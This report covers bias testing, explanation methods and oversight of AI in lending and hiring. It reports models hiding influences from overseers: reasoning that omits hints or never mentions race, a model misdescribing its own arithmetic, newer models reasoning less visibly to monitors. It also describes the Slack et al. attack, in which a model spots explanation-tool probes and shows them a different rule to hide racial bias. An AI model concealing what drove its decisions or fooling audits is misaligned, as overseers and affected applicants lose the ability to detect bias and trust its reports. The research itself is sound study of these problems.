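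Correction helped most where the original gap was large. It narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset with a large gap, and in 13 of the 14 when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. It worsened three of four combinations that were nearly fair to begin with. Small groups can distort the results because one person can determine a group's error rate. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and one model's gap in error rates fell from 100 points, the largest possible, to 30 once Narla excluded such groups.

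### Question-answering tests for language models

A language model has no fixed purpose, so a tester has to choose what to ask it. An early approach was to use multiple-choice questions. BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, contains about 58,000 of them. In some, the text does not give the answer. For example, a grandfather and his grandson were both trying to book a taxi with a phone app, and the question is which of them was struggling. The correct answer is that one can't tell, and a model that keeps choosing the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. In others, the text gives the answer, and testers can measure whether the model makes more mistakes when that answer goes against the stereotype.

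A good score on such tests is weak evidence of how a model makes decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced when the models gave advice on salary negotiation, and another in which models that passed explicit tests still followed stereotypes when they compared two job candidates. One likely reason is that BBQ's ambiguous questions reward a model for declining to choose, while an employer who asks for the best five applicants requires it to choose. Developers have also had years to train models on questions that are obviously about race or gender.

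### Hiring audits that change only the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications with different names. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita and colleagues. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model much more cheaply.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to candidates for real US job postings. Each of the 24,024 pairs of candidates had the same education and work history and differed only in name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. The "yes" went to the white-sounding name in 953 of these and to the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. The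 13 models released from 2024 to April 2026 either had no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods reversed the older bias and have since been moving models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their results can't show that older models generally favoured white candidates. The test was also very simple, with one fixed prompt and a one-word answer.

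A more realistic prompt can reveal bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple résumé test that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same anti-discrimination instructions, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. In one open model, Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any of their tests was 12 points, and the bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

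Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it remained after they deleted them. The gap disappeared when they asked the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read it would not have noticed the bias.

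Selectivity may affect the measured bias because the model has a small preference that matters only for borderline candidates. A test in which nearly everyone passes, or nearly everyone fails, has few such candidates and would show little bias. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% instruction, so the researchers had to use an earlier version. The explanation about borderline candidates is a guess, but it suggests testing a model at the acceptance rate the employer will use.

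Removing names from résumés does not fully solve the problem, because other details can reveal the same information. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left out the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction, u, that stands for race. If b is the midpoint between the two averages along that direction, they replaced each list v with

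v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction. The change moves every candidate to the midpoint on race and leaves the rest of the list alone. They did the same for gender. In the open models they tested, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, even when the only clue was the college. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a bank or employer that rents a model from a vendor usually does not have.

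### Different outputs, different biases

A model that favours women in one task may favour men in another. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same qualifications but different signs of gender and ethnicity, and asked five models to estimate salaries. Each model answered as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. An employer that tested for bias only in interview selection could miss a difference in pay.

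Names explain only part of that difference. The male résumés also used words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The choice of words had a more consistent effect. An employer might regard that effect as a legitimate response to the résumé, or as stereotyping introduced through the applicant's own writing.

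Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and the order of the candidates affected the results about as much as race or gender did. A tester who always put the white candidate first could mistake a preference for the first candidate for racial bias. Running each pair in both orders prevents this mistake.

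Bias can also affect people who are only asking a question. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about how models answer factual questions, included three small tests of identity on five open models. In one, the models filled in a missing word in sentences about workers. They called nurses "she" 117 times and "he" once, and engineers "he" 73 times and "she" once. In about three-quarters of the sentences they used "they" or no pronoun. One model chose a gendered pronoun 1% of the time and another 61%, but none reversed the stereotype for nurses, engineers or doctors. Sadi and colleagues point out that a model that defaults to "they" may still associate these jobs with a gender without showing it.

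In another test, the models answered medical questions at greater length when the user gave an identity. Anonymous users got 188 words on average, patients 259, and physicians and researchers 268 each. Sadi and colleagues measured only length, so the longer answers may not have been better. In the last test, claiming to be an expert did not make the models drop safety warnings. Warnings appeared in 91% of answers to anonymous users, 94% to physicians and 90% to researchers. Patients got them 99% of the time, but their prompt also said they had just been prescribed something, which could itself call for caution.

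None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and their results vary with the model, the prompt and the task. A published score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the invented bank's assistant with the bank's own prompts and policy documents. The bank could take real applications, change only the details that indicate group membership, and compare the assistant's drafts.

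### Monitoring when nobody records group membership

Such a test is also useful after release, because the bank can rerun it whenever the vendor changes the model and doesn't need data on its customers' race. But it does not show how the model affects real customers. To compare refusal rates across racial groups, the bank has to know each customer's race. US lenders collect this information for mortgages, but federal rules generally stop them from asking for it for other consumer loans.

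Lenders and regulators often estimate which group an applicant belongs to from their surname and address. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.2% of all the people in B and 1% of those in A. Multiplying gives 0.12 for B and 0.40 for A, so the applicant has a 23% chance (0.12 out of 0.52) of belonging to B. Adding up these chances over thousands of applicants gives an estimated refusal rate for each group. But the errors are systematic. People in B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods may be richer than others in B, and the method counts them largely as A, which can distort the estimated gap in refusal rates.

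In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, use such data if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit who can see the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 10(5) does not oblige customers to reveal anything, so a provider may still lack the data.

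Once a bank has the figures, it has to decide when a change is large enough to act on. Narla proposes keeping a running total, to which the monitor adds each week any amount by which the gap between groups exceeds 11 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A gap that stays at 13 points adds 2 a week and triggers the alarm in the sixth week, even if no single week stands out. Narla has tested this only on simulated changes.

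### Mobley v. Workday and the federal retreat

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US court case about bias in hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

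The court has not decided whether the tools are biased. The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday opposed nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up an age-discrimination group of more than 15,000 people. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says two companies built the three challenged features, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

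That is a serious argument against treating all applicants alike, since different software with different settings may have screened them. But more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a biased tool could reject the same person at hundreds of employers, rather than at just one as a biased recruiter would. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

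While this private case continues, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, the legal theory behind it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission set out to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the rule that implements federal lending law, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

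The order argues that disparate-impact liability makes employers answer for unequal results even if they treated everyone the same. It says this gives them a reason to balance their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination and can mean passing over the best candidate. Defenders reply that the law never banned unequal results as such, because an employer can justify a practice that the job requires. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove, and for software this seems right. In Obermeyer's study, sick Black patients missed out on care, which could happen without anyone at the hospitals intending harm.

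The executive order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims over hiring. Employers also have another legal reason to test models for bias. A model that favours Black or female candidates, as many did in the audits, could expose an employer to disparate-treatment claims from white or male applicants, and the administration has encouraged such claims.

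States and cities have their own rules. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Employers must publish the selection ratios for each group, but the law sets no acceptable ratio. In December 2025 the state comptroller found that the city was enforcing the law poorly.

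## Explanations of model decisions, 2016 to 2026

Bias tests can show that a lender refuses one group too often, but a refused applicant also wants to know why the lender refused her. A loan officer can find the reason in a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and so on. Nobody can read a model with thousands of interacting parts this way, and since 2016 researchers have published several methods for explaining such models' decisions.

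### Reasons, understanding and records

The people who ask a bank for an explanation need different things. A refused applicant needs a reason, so that she can correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. A validator needs to understand how the model behaves across all applicants, including those it gets wrong. An auditor needs a record of the inputs, the model version, the output and the officer who signed, so that someone can reconstruct the decision years later.

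An explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her mortgage if her debt had been 15% lower, she knows what to do, but a validator still doesn't know whether the model treats her neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A complete log can satisfy an auditor even if nobody understands the model. For a language model, the log also has to include the prompt and any documents the software retrieved.

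*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, similarly distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation covers one output and mainly serves customers, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour and mainly serves developers, validators and regulators. The paper also separates explainability (why a model produced an output) from interpretability (how the model's inner workings produced it), but notes that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round.

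### LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain a refusal, the software makes many copies of the application with small random changes, such as a slightly higher income or one missed payment fewer, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. If f is the model, g is the simple formula and w(z) is a weight that is larger for copies z that resemble the real application, LIME looks for a g that uses few inputs and keeps this sum small:

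Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weights in g are the explanation. They might show that, for applicants like this one, each extra missed payment adds about 8 percentage points to the estimated risk. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so a bank can use it on a vendor's model. In the 2016 paper, LIME showed that an image classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw the researchers had introduced deliberately.

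The results depend on how much the copies vary. If they vary a lot, the simple formula averages over parts of the model that treat applicants differently. If they vary very little, a small irregularity in the model can dominate the result. The copies are also generated randomly, so two runs can rank the inputs differently.

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values to game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP was one of the two most widely used explanation methods at UK financial firms.

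Suppose a model estimates a default risk of 10% at baseline, 30% with missed payments only, 20% with high debt only and 50% with both. An applicant with both is 40 percentage points above the baseline. The share attributed to each problem depends on which one is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Points from missed payments | Points from high debt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed payments first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
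| High debt first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

Missed payments therefore contribute 25 points and high debt 15, which add up to the full 40. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only those inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

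People can easily misread these figures. Without the missed payments, the risk would fall by 30 points (from 50% to 20%), not by 25. The figures also depend on the baseline. Compared with people who already have high debt, whose baseline risk is 20%, the same applicant's risk is 30 points higher, and missed payments account for all of the difference. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who sees only the result can't tell which baseline the bank used.

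A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the application that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using these in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without revealing how its model works. If x is the application, the software searches for

the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is below the cutoff.

Suppose the bank lends when the estimated risk is below 35%. The applicant's estimated risk would have been 20% without the missed payments or 30% without the high debt, so either change would have been enough for approval. The Shapley values attribute more of her risk to the missed payments, but she cannot undo those, whereas paying down the debt would be enough to get her the loan.

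"Closest" needs a definition because there is no common scale for comparing $1,000 of income with a year at the same address. One change can also cause another. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her time with her employer drops to zero, and the model may penalise that. The bank may also replace the model before she reapplies and refuse her even though she made the suggested changes.

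### Experiments that weakened trust in explanations

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that an explanation can look sensible while having little to do with the model. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting from the final layer, which ruined its ability to recognise anything. A map that reflects what the classifier learned should then change a great deal. Some methods passed this test, but one called guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as before. It mostly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector does, so a viewer could take a neatly outlined bird as proof that the classifier had relied on the bird.

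This result does not discredit LIME or SHAP, because they work differently from saliency maps. But a validator can apply the same test to any of these methods by damaging a copy of the model and checking that the explanations change.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models designed to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these cases, then used it to apply one rule to real people and another to artificial cases. In a test on the COMPAS data, the model classified real defendants by race alone and artificial ones by an irrelevant feature. LIME and SHAP mostly identified the irrelevant feature as the basis for the model's decisions, although the technique worked less well on SHAP.

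A dishonest developer can use this attack to hide bias, so a regulator shouldn't accept a vendor's SHAP chart as proof that a model ignores race. The attack depends on deliberate deception, so it doesn't show that explanations of ordinary models usually hide bias. A paired test, which changes only the race in a real defendant's record, would probably have detected the attack because the changed record still resembles real data.

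Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. The lack of a measure may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Validators cannot backtest explanations as they do default forecasts, because they can later see whether a borrower defaulted, but nobody ever observes the true reason for a decision.

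### The argument for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She pointed out that an explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If a simplified version agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, who have no way of knowing that their explanations are wrong.

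Rudin also rejected the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules to predict rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS does. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can quickly check the age, sex and prior offences the model used. COMPAS uses more than 100 pieces of information, and a typing error in one of them could go unnoticed.

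A simple model can also reveal errors that testing misses. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described such an error in models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One readable rule learned from the data was that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records, because the hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate on test data and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see the pattern in it.

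In the best-known reply, also from 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI by careful trials, as it does drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. He warned that insisting on an explanation could mean using a less accurate model and harming more patients.

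That is a reasonable standard, but much stricter than a good score on a test set. A drug trial compares outcomes for patients who get the drug and patients who don't. The pneumonia model did well on old records but would have failed a trial like that. A vendor can also update a model every few months, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after the trial. And a trial cannot show whether a bank misread one person's pay slip, which a refused borrower may need to find out.

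Rudin's examples mostly come from tables of data with meaningful columns, which is how banks store credit records. Her case for interpretable models is strong there, and a bank that wants a black-box credit score should have to show that a scorecard performs worse. She offers less help with free text, because no short list of rules can read an applicant's paperwork and draft a letter.

### What language models write about their reasoning

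A bank can ask a language model for the reasons behind a decision. Many newer models also write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This passage influences the answer because the model computes each token from all the text before it, but it may leave out other influences. In the résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks, decisions varied with race and gender, but the written reasoning never mentioned either.

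Researchers use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions it.

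Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

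In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% and had little to do with model size. Acknowledgment also varied considerably with the type of hint.

| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Switches | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
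|---|---:|---:|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| An expert believes it | 2,034 | 54% |
| Hidden tags list it as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79% |

The low rate for expert opinion is a problem for a bank because an officer who types "this one looks weak to me" before asking for a draft has given the assistant this kind of hint.

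The faithfulness rates of 25% and 70%, reported a year apart, are not directly comparable because Young tested a different set of models and used more explicit hints. For DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, Young found a rate of 75%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to the wording of the hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement.

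Faithfulness rates depend just as much on how the passages are scored. The figures above come from one AI judge, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted certain keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges, put the overall rate at 83%. For expert hints it gave 97% instead of 54%, probably because a passage can mention the professor without showing how much the professor's view influenced the answer. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by the second method and seventh by the first. A bank therefore can't compare two vendors' faithfulness rates unless the same people measured both in the same way.

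A rougher keyword count found that the hint appeared in about 88% of reasoning passages but only 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of reasoning passages and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, which may be too strong, since the prompt asked for a single choice and a short answer has little room for background. Still, customers normally see only the answer, and a bank that doesn't keep the reasoning loses the more informative text.

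Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. A passage showing that the model used a planted answer is strong evidence of a problem, while the absence of anything suspicious is only weak evidence that there was no problem.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning may become harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

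### Tracing a model's internal computation

Researchers can also look for influences on an answer in the model's internal numbers. Each layer of a language model turns one long list of numbers into another, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Researchers often train a simpler network to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features", which are patterns that tend to appear with one concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones and draw a graph of the main links between the prompt and the answer. To check the graph, they suppress a feature in the model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

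In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which it had not used. The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

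A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, turns a layer's internal state into words. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many text positions to make one fixed conversion for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their version sorts internal states into groups, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. It was better than the original lens at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they describe the work as preliminary.

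Other researchers are using similar calculations to detect unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words which concepts appear inside the model as it writes each token, and how they pass from layer to layer. They train a classifier on these descriptions to detect when the written reasoning doesn't match the computation. The method works on several datasets and types of model. However, any classifier of this kind learns from examples that someone has labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and Young's results show how much the labels can differ between two reasonable labelling methods.

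In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand AI systems' inner workings before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. The company's interpretability team had long aimed for a full account of how models work, which has proved difficult to achieve. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Converting internal states into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on it, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

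For now, these tools are more useful for investigating a known failure than for certifying that a model has none. An investigator who knows that a model attacked a real company can look for what caused that decision, and Anthropic's team has helped with several such investigations. A validator would have to rule out every cause of failure in every situation, using a method that often gives no clear answer. A bank that rents its model usually can't use these tools.

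### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, according to a Federal Register notice (Justia, 2024). The lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*).

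In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said this duty still applies when an algorithm is so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons. NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises the question. In a second circular, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest box on its sample form if that was not the real reason. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

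The duty to give reasons remains in the law and the regulation, and the official comments on the regulation were still on the bureau's website in August 2026. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to repayment. The comments contain no exception for complex models, so lenders that use such models must still meet these requirements, even though the withdrawal removed a clear statement about algorithms.

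The notice can still be very short. The CFPB does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. The agency also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

The comments describe two ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change the answer. Suppose a scorecard gives these points:

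| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Debt | 15 | 35 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant scores 10 points lower on payment history and 20 lower on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she scores 30 points lower on payment history and 25 lower on debt, so payment history is the main reason. The lender may use either method, or another that gives substantially similar results. If the lender can list four reasons, both factors will probably appear either way.

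The rules become harder to follow when a language model drafts the decision. If an officer refuses an application that passed the credit score, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found a model that cited credit history for applications that contained none. An officer who signed such a draft would send the applicant a false reason, and the bank would unintentionally break the rule.

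### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law requires an explanation of an automated decision to do more than list factors. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

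The company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but need not disclose its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

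This right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and applies to decisions a machine makes alone. The Court interprets that condition broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve whatever an outside agency's score suggests.

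Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which people play a larger part. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, can ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system to December 2027, so Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before then.

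None of these laws gives an applicant a way to check whether the stated reason is the real one. She can notice that a fact is wrong, but only the lender, its validators or a regulator with access can run the model again with a different address.

### How much explainability supervisors should require

Bank supervisors often require explainability without using the word. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from five countries and found that few mention it directly, but all expect banks to document how their models work and check that the design is sound. Rules on models bought from vendors vary. SR 11-7 let banks adjust their tests when a vendor withheld details, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every commercial language model.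 In a 2024 UK survey, about half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies supplied it.

Banks also have to rate the risk of each model, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. An opaque model in a high-risk use will probably get a high rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the strictest explanation requirements therefore apply to the models that are hardest to explain.

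They propose that banks set a standard of explainability for each use of a model according to the risk of that use, and that developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that narrowly misses the standard could still be approved if it performs clearly and significantly better. The bank would then need extra safeguards, such as frequent repeat tests, human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions. Supervisors could limit the use of such models in calculating capital to certain kinds of loan, or set a higher minimum for the capital requirements they produce.

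This is a sensible compromise for validators, because repeated testing can make up for some of what they can't see inside the model. It helps refused applicants much less, because a US lender must give them specific reasons however accurate its model is. The invented bank could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from the paperwork, having the applicant confirm them, and then making the decision with a scorecard that anyone can read.

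## Human oversight and its limits, 2018 to 2026

A borrower who is refused a loan and can't tell whether the stated reasons are true may still want a person to review her case. Lawmakers increasingly require this. The EU's GDPR has restricted fully automated decisions since May 2018, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that require some human involvement when AI makes decisions. Such rules help only if the person notices the machine's errors, and in experiments people often miss them.

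### The human reviewer in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal consequences for them or affects them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

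A human reviewer can consider facts that an application form doesn't cover, such as a hospital stay that explains three missed payments. But in a 1992 draft of the law that preceded the GDPR, the European Commission warned that people might give a computer's result too much weight because it seems objective.

The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a version of this problem. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, which said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But a German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, the agency would not have to explain it to the applicant, and the lender could not do so because it generally didn't know how the agency had reached the score.

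Article 22 may change because the Commission has proposed loosening it in a package of amendments to EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of the member states' position dropped the idea. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must still settle a final text with the European Parliament.

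The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

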